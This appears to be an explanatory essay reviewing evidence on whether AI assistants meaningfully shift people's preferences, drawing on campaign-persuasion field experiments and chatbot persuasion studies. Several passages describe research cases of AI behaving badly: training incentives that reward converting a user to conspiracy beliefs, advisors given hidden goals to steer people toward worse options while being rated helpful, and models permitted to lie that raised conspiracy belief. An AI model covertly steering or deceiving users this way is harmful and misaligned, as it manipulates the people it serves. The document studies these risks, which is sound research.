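# Is AI influence on what people want weak, or nothing new? The skeptical replies and the evidence

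## What does it mean to say that AI influence on preferences is weak, or not special?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, usually describe the goal as a system that acts according to its users' preferences. A preference is wanting something or ranking it above an alternative, as when someone prefers one phone or tax policy to another, or a quiet life to a prosperous one. But people who ask for advice sometimes come away wanting something different. If the assistant changed what they want, we can no longer conclude that it serves them well just because it gives them what they want.

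Suppose Dana, a hospital nurse, uses the same assistant for a year. In January she wants an office job with better pay and a cheap second-hand car, and she opposes rent control in her city. She discusses all of this with the assistant. By December she wants to stay in nursing, has bought a new electric car on credit and supports rent control. She is happy with the assistant, which did well by her December preferences, but by her January preferences it talked her out of a raise and into debt. She may have learned things she needed to know, or the assistant may just have tended to praise caring professions and new cars. She would be equally satisfied either way, so her satisfaction doesn't show which happened.

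*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. In the standard model, a fixed reward function scores each of an AI system's actions, and training favors actions that add up to a high score. The paper instead lets the scores depend on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In its toy example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further showing at +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so on any run longer than two steps, a system that maximizes Bob's moment-by-moment approval does best by converting him, even if nobody intends it to.

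Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences removes that incentive, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each either rewarded influence the person might not want or was so cautious that the system often did best by doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that when people form their preferences during the interaction, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy.

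Some evidence suggests that satisfaction is a poor test. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues gave some AI advisors a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Participants' preferences moved toward the worse options by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 76% to 87% of participants, depending on the advisor and the type of decision, called these advisors helpful. The researchers built the advisors to mislead, so the result does not show that ordinary assistants steer people this way.

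All of this matters in practice only if AI's influence on preferences is not negligible and is of a kind that deserves special attention. Skeptics argue either that the influence is weak or that it is not special.

### Two families of reply

Some skeptics argue that AI influence on preferences is weak. Their argument goes back to research on elections and mass media, including a 1960 review in which Joseph Klapper concluded that mass communication has minimal effects. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, quotes several modern versions. Nickerson and Rogers thought campaign activity was very unlikely to have sizable effects. Tesler and Zaller wrote that most persuasion effects decay quickly. Stanley and colleagues found that people mostly stuck with their first decision, regardless of which reasons they read. But Druckman also quotes careful studies which concluded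 that campaigns do persuade and that media effects can last. He traces the conflict to differences in speakers, topics, audiences and settings. If he is right, persuasion is not weak as a general rule, and whether it is weak when it comes from chatbots has to be tested.

Several writers have made versions of this argument about AI. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the outsized effects people had predicted. In *Generative AI and elections*, an article drawn from that review, they name scarce attention as the main bottleneck, since a message can't change the minds of people who don't see it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, grants that current models persuade well in experiments but calls persuasiveness the easy part. He still doubts whether AI can get people's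 attention and shift views they already hold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and in foreign influence operations, and found no sign of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, trusts the small effects seen in the world more than the large ones found in experiments.

David Rand, whose own experiments found that chatbots can sway voters, accepts part of the skeptical case. He points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them. The claim that people resist persuasion is more doubtful. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, start from the view that people are not gullible and respond more to strong arguments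 than to weak ones, which may partly explain why mass persuasion is so hard. But their experiments found that AI models allowed to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy theory substantially, as well as lower it.

The other family of replies holds that AI influence is nothing special. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce but gives bad actors no new capabilities. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, writes that mass persuasion through digital technology is not new. Simon and Altay add that people have always been able to lie, and that societies have kept communication useful by tracking reputations and punishing liars. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, raise the same possibility without endorsing it. On this view,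 advertisers, campaigns and governments have long refined persuasion, so language models may add little to the best human messages, or the messages on both sides may cancel out.

Calling AI influence "nothing special" can mean that AI adds little to the influence people would meet anyway. It can also mean that AI influence resembles influences people already accept from friends, newspapers and advertisers, and so calls for no special concern. This second, moral claim is the parity argument, and a person could accept it while thinking AI influence is enormous.

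Most of these skeptics write about elections and disinformation, where a campaign has to win the attention of voters who never asked to hear from it. Dana opened the app herself, so the skeptics' best-supported point, that attention is scarce, applies least to her. But unlike a campaign, an assistant helping with a recipe usually isn't arguing for anything.

### Belief, attitude, preference and choice

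Influence can change a person's beliefs, attitudes, preferences or choices. A belief is what a person takes to be true, such as that electric cars are cheap to run. An attitude is a favorable or unfavorable view of something, usually measured with a survey rating. A preference ranks one thing above another, and a choice is what the person does, such as signing a loan.

One of these can easily change without the others. Druckman describes a standard model in which a person's attitude to something is the sum of their ratings of its aspects, each weighted by how much that aspect matters to them. Say Dana rates the electric car +6 on running costs and −4 on price, and gives each a weight of one half. Her attitude is 3 − 2 = +1. The assistant then tells her nothing new but keeps bringing up running costs, until that aspect has a weight of 0.8 and price has 0.2. Her attitude rises to 4.8 − 0.8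 = +4, though none of her beliefs has changed. If her attitude to the second-hand car is +5, she still prefers that one. Even if she comes to prefer the electric car, she may not buy it, because the bank could refuse her the loan.

Experiments show the same gaps. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models urged people in the UK to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effect on attitudes was almost unrelated to the effect on signing (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

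In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) found that participants judged AI advisors more convincing than human ones, but their donations did not differ whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) gave some of about 4,000 Americans a short conversation with an AI assistant about inflation. The conversation barely changed their understanding of economics, but it did change how their expectations affected their spending. So a study that finds no change in belief cannot rule out a change in behavior, and a large shift in attitude does not guarantee one. Most persuasion research measures attitudes, so both worriers and skeptics often rely on an indirect measure of what they care about.

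### How researchers measure influence

We can't tell from Dana's story what changed her mind. It might have been new colleagues or the news. A randomized experiment addresses this problem by randomly assigning some people to get the message or conversation (the treatment) and others to a control group that doesn't. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their average outcomes afterwards is the effect of the treatment.

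For example, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, to separate persuasion from the effects of talking to a chatbot and answering twice. Ordinary online workers moved people 4.7 points more than the control chat did. AI moved them 12.9 points more than the control chat, which was 8.2 points more than the workers did.

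That figure is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved from, say, 40 to 53, or that about one person in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest did not move. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually convert effects to standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another on the outcome. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations is about 11 points. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports effects in both standard deviations and percentage points. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against some participants' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. Their attitudes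 moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. These percentage points measure the share of people who give an answer, so the 21 is not directly comparable to the 12.9 above.

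### Adding up influence

A large effect per conversation can still come to very little in total, and a small one can come to a lot. Roughly:

total influence = people reached × contacts per person × shift per contact × share of the shift that lasts

Tadepalli cites a 2026 campaign whose chatbots got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. At that rate, a campaign that texted a million voters would get replies from 17,000. If each of them had one conversation and shifted by the full 12.9 points, and half of that shift lasted until election day, the average shift across the million voters would be 0.017 × 12.9 × 0.5, or about 0.11 points.

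The assistant has already reached Dana. If 40 of her conversations with it in a year touch on her job, each moves her a quarter of a point in the same direction, and half of that shift lasts, she ends up 5 points from where she began. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the effects of separate conversations add up, which they may not. Simon and Altay cite evidence that people grow more skeptical of persuasive ads as they see more of them, and nudges in opposite directions cancel. Kalla's stealth result in effect measures the last three factors together, for one policy over eight weeks, and it was close to zero.

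| Objection | What is supposed to be small | Who argues it |
|---|---|---|
| Few people pay attention | People reached | Simon; Tadepalli |
| Chatbots cannot force users into an argument | Contacts per person | Kalla |
| People stick to their views | Shift per contact | Stanley and colleagues; Simon and Altay |
| Effects fade | Share that lasts | Tesler and Zaller |
| Others already do it | The difference between the total with AI and the total without it | *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* |

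The cost saving in that last row is moderate. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

### Can both replies be true?

The two kinds of reply are hard to combine. Anyone who says that friends, media and advertisers shape people's wants all the time has granted that such influence can be strong. That makes it hard for someone who thinks the influence is weak to excuse AI by pointing to how much influence other people already have.

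A skeptic can hold both views by separating single messages from long exposure. One leaflet does almost nothing, but twenty years of the same newspaper or the same spouse may do a great deal. In the formula, the shift per contact is tiny, but there are many contacts and each renews the effect of the last. Simon and Altay argue along similar lines. They doubt that extra messages matter partly because most people rely on a few sources they trust, and they expect a poor phone video shared by the BBC to have far more impact than a polished one from a stranger. Cancellation could also reconcile the two views, because many voices pulling in different directions can shape a person deeply even if removing any one of them changes little.

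Separating messages from exposure also creates a problem for the skeptic. An assistant that Dana has consulted several times a week for a year seems more like the newspaper than the leaflet, so the skeptic has to argue that assistants seldom push in a steady direction or that people do not treat them as trusted sources. Kalla's experiment is good evidence for the skeptic, because its chatbot did push in a steady direction and still moved people very little.

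In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin got a quite different result. They had 50 specialists in causal analysis work through a dataset with an AI agent. A coin flip had decided beforehand which of two defensible options the agent would favor at each decision. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and only 15% of them mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. Kalla's participants already had a view, which the chatbot argued against when the subject happened to come up, whereas the specialists had a decision to make and an agent there to help them with it.

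## Why does political persuasion so often fail?

The idea that persuasion mostly fails comes from studies of American elections. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. In *The People's Choice*, they distinguished three effects a campaign can have: activating undecided people to support the side they already leaned toward, reinforcing a choice people have already made, and converting people to the other side. They found plenty of reinforcement and few converts. The study covered one county in one year, and Lowery and De Fleur warn in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* against treating its findings as universal.

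Klapper's 1960 review turned results like these into the minimal-effects thesis, but he was more careful than the name suggests. In *Uses and Gratifications*, Papacharissi summarizes the book as saying that media effects are minor, but also indirect, slow and dependent on many psychological and social factors. Klapper (1963) disliked yes-or-no questions such as whether mass media debase people's tastes. He wrote that researchers kept concluding that media are rarely the main cause and tend to reinforce what the audience is already disposed to think.

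Later researchers mostly rejected the minimal-effects thesis. Party loyalties had loosened, and Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes* describes the idea that if voters were becoming more volatile, the media might be able to shift opinion decisively within a month-long campaign. By 2015, the political scientist Gary Jacobson had concluded in a review that the thesis had not survived. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, thought this conclusion was premature because most of the evidence for it came from studies without random assignment, from primaries, or from experiments that measured opinions long before anyone voted.

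### What the field experiments found

In a field experiment on persuasion, a real campaign contacts only a random part of its target list. Kalla and Broockman averaged the results of 40 such experiments in a meta-analysis, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, door-to-door canvassing, television and online ads. Kalla later ran the eight-week chatbot experiment.

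| Type of election and contact | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

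The first row means that late contact persuades about one voter in 800, or about one in 175 even at the top of the interval. The exceptions are less certain than the averages suggest. Early contact has a clear effect, of about 3.2 points, only if we leave out one study in which seven kinds of advertising had no detectable effect. The estimate for primary elections is based on seven results, which range from 0.4 points for automated calls to 42 for visits by the candidate in person. Ballot measures, where people vote directly on a policy, are the most certain exception.

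This evidence included little on face-to-face conversation. Eight earlier studies of personal contact close to a general election found an average effect of −2 points, with a margin of error of more than 3. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organization that canvasses door to door. Seven were randomized experiments. The other two compared changes in opinion between voters the canvassers had reached and voters they had not. That comparison is valid only if both groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount without canvassing.

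For the experiments, Working America first recruited voters to online surveys with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that few people would connect the survey with the canvass. Canvassers then knocked, checked who had answered and delivered either a political pitch or a placebo message. In the pitch, they asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained the candidates' records on it. The follow-up surveys compared only people who had come to the door. Canvassers had spoken to all of them, so a failure to persuade could not be explained by voters missing the message.

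Working America's canvass raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia mayoral primary, and it raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina. But it failed to persuade voters close to the 2016 general election. When the researchers measured support in the last two months before that election, the average effect in the randomized experiments was −0.005 standard deviations, or a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, which is well within the margin of error. When they combined the new studies with the old ones, the average effect of personal contact close to a general election was 0.58 points, with an interval that still included zero.

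The old reply that both sides persuade people but cancel each other out doesn't explain such findings. Suppose each side's canvassers move voters by 5 points. Voters who hear from both end up where they started, and the polls show no change. In an experiment, though, only the treatment group hears from Working America. The rival campaign doesn't know who is in which group, so it reaches both equally. The treatment group ends at 5 − 5 = 0 and the control group at 0 − 5 = −5, a difference of 5 points that the experiment would have found.

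Individual randomization leaves open the possibility that one more contact does nothing because the voter has already had so many. Kalla and Broockman answer that the vast majority of voters in their studies had no other persuasive visit, and that contact does work in hard-fought ballot campaigns. They concede that effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, came closer to testing a whole campaign with an $8.9 million social media ad program that ran for eight months. They found no effect on average turnout, but turnout doesn't show whom people voted for.

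Campaigns did sometimes persuade voters late in a general election. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group used a survey to identify pro-choice voters, many of whom didn't realize that their Republican senator was not consistently pro-choice. Its letters to these voters moved their votes by 3.9 points. The voters were cross-pressured, meaning that their party and their view on an issue favored different candidates. Working America used its own early experiments to find responsive voters. Kalla and Broockman report in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. In their main paper, they warn that the late successes could be flukes. Few campaigns can use these methods anyway, because they require expensive experiments or surveys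 that most voters never answer.

### Why a knock on the door changes so little

A message can persuade people by telling them something new or by making them give more weight to something they already know. Kalla and Broockman argue that neither works well close to a general election.

One obstacle is that most voters already decide by party label. People's views on issues increasingly match their party's, so learning more about the candidates tends to give them another reason to vote as they would have anyway. Druckman describes an attitude as a weighted sum. For example, a voter who rates a candidate −6 on party and +4 on jobs, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, has an attitude of −4.2 + 1.2 = −3. If a canvasser talks about jobs until the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the attitude becomes −3.6 + 1.6 = −2, and the candidate still doesn't get the vote. On a ballot measure with no party label, the same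 voter might give equal weight to a −4 for cost and a +4 for better schools, for a total of 0. Shifting the weights by the same 0.1, to 0.4 and 0.6, gives −1.6 + 2.4 = +0.8, which makes the vote a yes.

By election day, voters have also heard most of the arguments, because the news has repeated them for weeks. Someone who still doesn't know a candidate's position has probably had many chances to learn it and didn't care to, so a leaflet is unlikely to inform them either.

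Competing messages also limit persuasion. A canvasser gets a voter thinking about jobs, but the other side's ads raise something else, and soon the voter has every relevant consideration in mind again, including party. Studies that Kalla and Broockman cite found that hearing both sides limits the effect of emphasizing one consideration and often eliminates it. This differs from the cancellation that randomization rules out, in which every message works and a rival message then reverses it. Here, if voters already have all the considerations in mind, another reminder has no effect to reverse.

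The timing of effects fits this account. In four field studies of general elections, contact early in the campaign raised support by 3 to 6 points when researchers measured it right away. When they measured again closer to election day, they could no longer detect a gain in any of the four. In three of the four races, researchers also tested the same treatment late in the campaign, and it had no clear effect even immediately.

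Druckman points out that we can't tell why a message failed just from the fact that it did. Voters may resist anything that goes against their party, or they may listen fairly but already know enough. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tried to separate these explanations with four survey experiments on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. Voters then knew much more about Donald Trump than about Joe Biden. If party loyalty alone explained why persuasion fails, messages about either man should have had equally little effect.

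In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, Kalla says that messages about Biden moved the vote margin by about 4 points and messages about Trump by about 1.5. Praise for Biden also moved Republicans, strong ones about as much as weak ones. Specific messages worked better than vague ones. Kalla doesn't expect effects this large outside a survey, where people answer seconds after reading. But the gap between the two candidates is good evidence that people are hard to persuade partly because of what they already know, and not just because they are stubborn.

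### Do small averages hide large effects?

Some ads could work very well on the right audience even if the average effect is near zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for such ads in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they randomly assigned Americans to watch current presidential campaign ads or, as a placebo, a car insurance ad. In all, they tested 49 political ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

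The average ad moved ratings of its target by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, in the direction its makers intended. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Effects varied little across experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.07 scale points for ratings and 2 percentage points for vote intention. Attack ads did about as well as positive ones. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

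According to the paper's *Errata*, the largest estimate in any week was 0.43 scale points, nearly nine times the average. With one or two thousand people per experiment, chance alone will produce a few results like this. If journals had printed only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen a few large effects in both directions and looked for reasons. Some of the older evidence for powerful campaigns may have arisen this way.

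The ad results only partly fit Kalla and Broockman's explanation. Effects on vote choice did seem to shrink as the election approached. But ads worked no better in the primary season than in the general election campaign, when party labels should have weakened them. That may be because Clinton and Trump were already so famous that few voters in March were hearing about either for the first time.

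Small effects can still matter. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one extra ad in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, and note that effects of this size could decide a close race. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Tappin, Slezak and colleagues analyzed 617 ads that 51 US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. They found that the differences between ads were small but large enough to matter. Effects may be even smaller outside surveys. In *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue that research overstates campaign effects when it isolates one element from the many other influences in real politics. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran digital ads that were shown more than 1.1 million times and found very little change in the actual vote.

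### Conversations that did change attitudes

Talking to people can still change their minds. Kalla and Broockman point to a field experiment they published in 2016, in which conversations at the door durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. The method, called deep canvassing, replaces the usual case for a candidate with a longer conversation in which the canvasser listens without judging and trades stories with the voter about their own lives.

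Druckman describes three field experiments that the pair published in 2020, on attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants and transgender people. Conversations that included such stories durably reduced people's support for excluding these groups, compared with a placebo conversation. In one experiment, they also worked better than conversations that used arguments alone. Canvassers tried to persuade people in both kinds of conversation, so the visit itself can't explain that difference. Druckman suggests that a story absorbs listeners and leaves them with less need to defend themselves.

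The people canvassed on their doorsteps weren't choosing between a Democrat and a Republican, so these results are compatible with an effect of zero in general elections. But they are evidence against the explanation that the effect is zero because people generally resist persuasion. Other research that Druckman reviews also counts against that explanation. People's attitudes to policies are easier to change than their attitudes to politicians, and one set of experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty changed people's views whether or not they considered the issue important.

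Campaigns may also be using the wrong messages. Kalla compares persuasion with early research on voter turnout, in which letters urging people to vote seemed useless. Researchers then tried letters that used social pressure, and these worked well at low cost. Experiments showing that today's campaign messages don't work therefore can't rule out that untried messages would.

### Do the same obstacles exist when someone asks an assistant?

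Suppose Dana, the nurse, had argued about rent control for years but had never looked into electric cars before asking her assistant about them. The obstacles that defeat campaigns apply very differently to the two subjects.

| Obstacle | Voting for president | Dana on rent control | Dana on electric cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label already answers the question | Yes, the party | Partly, if her party takes a side | No, though she may trust a brand |
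| The person has met the arguments | Mostly | Mostly | Hardly any |
| Rival messages arrive unasked | Constantly | During a local campaign | Some, from car ads |
| The persuader openly wants one answer | Yes | Not usually | Not usually |

The last row matters because, as Druckman notes, people often dislike those who push for change. A canvasser is plainly there to win a vote, but Dana went to the assistant for help.

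The table omits scarce attention, the bottleneck that Simon and Altay stress, because it cannot explain the canvassing results. Working America's voters heard the pitch at their doors and still weren't persuaded. So pointing out that Dana opened the app herself doesn't fully answer the skeptic. If she asked about two presidential candidates in the last week of October, she would be listening, but the party label and months of news coverage would still make her hard to persuade.

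Almost everything the assistant tells her about the car's charging, running costs or resale value is new to her, and the Biden experiments suggest that people change their views more when they know less. Much of that change may be ordinary learning. A person who finds out that a car costs half as much to run as she thought ought to like it more. The same ignorance would also make it easier to mislead her with a slanted account, since she has little to check it against.

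Dana could get a second opinion from her brother, who may hate electric cars, or from reviews, which are easy to find. But competing arguments don't always return people to their original view. In experiments that Druckman describes, people who heard two conflicting arguments went with the one from the more credible source. Dana may also decide before she hears the other side, since she can sign the loan the same evening. A voter whom a canvasser persuades in August has until November to hear it, and by then the effect has usually gone.

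Campaigns also struggle to find out which voters they can persuade and with what arguments. The Oregon group had to survey voters about abortion before it knew whom to write to. But when Dana asks an assistant for advice, she tells it that she is short of money and hates stopping for gas, so if it were trying to sell her the car, it would already have its best argument.

Most assistants aren't trying to sell a shopper anything, and a lack of obstacles to persuasion doesn't by itself push anyone in a particular direction. The campaign experiments show what would limit an assistant's influence if it consistently leaned one way, and for an unfamiliar purchase there is little to limit it. They can't show whether assistants do lean that way.

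Dana's career falls somewhere in between. She knows nursing from experience, so a chatbot is unlikely to tell her anything surprising about night shifts. But she has never worked in an office. A chatbot could change which job she prefers by changing how she pictures office work, even if her opinion of nursing stayed the same.

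## How far can an AI system move someone who is listening to it?

Canvassers often reached voters who listened and still didn't change their minds. Several research teams have tested whether chatbots do better. They gave each chatbot a position to argue and paid people to talk to it. These experiments show how much people's views change when an AI system tries to persuade them, which ordinary assistants may not do.

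### Policies are easier to shift than presidents

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is about policy. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

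Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. The conversations moved opinions an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with it.

Much of this effect doesn't require a conversation. Participants who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved 6.9 points, and those who talked to the same model moved 3.6 points more.

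In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in their national election. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The team also ran a test with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

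| Vote | Comparison | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | Pro-Harris or pro-Trump chatbot | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | Pro-Carney or pro-Poilievre chatbot | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish president, 2025 | Pro-Trzaskowski or pro-Nawrocki chatbot | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Ballot measure, people without a strong view | Vote-yes or vote-no chatbot | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
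| Ballot measure, strong opponents | Vote-yes or neutral chatbot | 14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| Ballot measure, strong supporters | Vote-no or neutral chatbot | 5.6 | 2.3 to 8.9 |

The experiments on the three elections had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so each of those gaps combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. Even so, people were much easier to sway on the ballot measure than on the US presidential race, as in the field experiments on canvassing and advertising.

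*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points. Voters had had longer to make up their minds about Trump than about Harris, so this resembles the 2020 finding that messages about Biden worked better than messages about Trump. The experiments can't show why the gap was more than three times as large in Canada and Poland, because those elections differed from the American one in many ways.

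Waldron notes that the American result, 3.9 points, is about four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, a senior researcher on both of these studies, told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points is "not a huge effect". Both descriptions are right because the ads had so little effect. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, conclude that AI persuasion operates on a different scale from advertising. That conclusion fits the results from Canada and Poland better than those from the United States.

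The chatbots also had an advantage that canvassers lack, because the researchers told the American participants before the conversation that the AI was neutral, and only afterwards that it had instructions to persuade.

### Chatbots against ads, debaters and canvassers

Comparing a chatbot in one study with an ad in another is risky because the participants and questions differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested both in the same survey in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

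In the first experiment, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which an advocate argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Others chatted with an AI model that argued for the same policy, and a third group watched an unrelated video. The advocate's video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The researchers planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but the ad failed to display, so they took an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. This gave 5.9 points for the ad and 13.6 for the chatbots.

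On immigration, a video of a minute or less had two thirds of the chatbot's effect. The presidential ads that Coppock and colleagues tested, also in surveys, moved vote intentions by only 0.7 points. The size of the effect depended far more on whether the subject was a famous candidate or a tuition policy than on whether an ad or an AI delivered the message.

An ad is a weak comparison for a chatbot because it can't reply. In the experiments where AI moved people 8.2 points more than online workers did, Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited much stronger human persuaders. One group was made up of the top performers in a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers. Another was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held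 around 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The best in each group could win £1,000. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
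| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any moment. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. The best human persuader in these contests was a coached debater, whose estimated effect of 9.9 points was 4 points below the AI average.

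A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then shortened the AI's replies to about 55 words and slowed them to about 92 seconds each, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This suggests that the AI's advantage came from fitting far more argument into the same conversation, not from arguing better than a champion debater. The chat system also slowed the humans down, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for an answer. A real campaign's staff could do both, so the AI might have a smaller lead over a well-organized team texting voters.

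### Why would more claims persuade more?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's lead comes from the number of factual claims it makes that someone could look up. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Slowing it down also lowered its ratings, most of all for the strength of its arguments and how much people had learned. Ratings for how well it understood people and how enjoyable it was fell about half as much.

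In a comparison of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were. Once the number of claims was taken into account, it made no clear difference whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

The 707-issue study provides similar evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight strategies. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, which had worked when people did it door to door, did worse than the simple instruction. That may only mean that AI models are bad at it, or that people don't want to exchange personal stories with a machine. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

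When Lin and colleagues banned the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the gap between the two sides shrank by 5.9 of its 10.0 points in Canada and by 7.7 of its 9.9 points in Poland.

Even if more claims do persuade more, the data fit at least three explanations. Suppose Dana's assistant gives her twelve facts in favor of an electric car. Each fact may persuade her a little. Or only one may persuade her, such as that she could charge the car cheaply overnight, in which case a long list helps mainly because it is more likely to include that fact. Or she may not weigh the facts at all and just conclude from the length of the list that the car must be good.

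If one well-chosen fact persuades Dana, an assistant that knows her well could do so in a single sentence. If the length of the list persuades her, knowing her would help much less, and she could protect herself by remembering that a long list is easy to produce.

Other results suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to a debater's average conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. So the coached debaters were more persuasive per claim, though nobody knows why.

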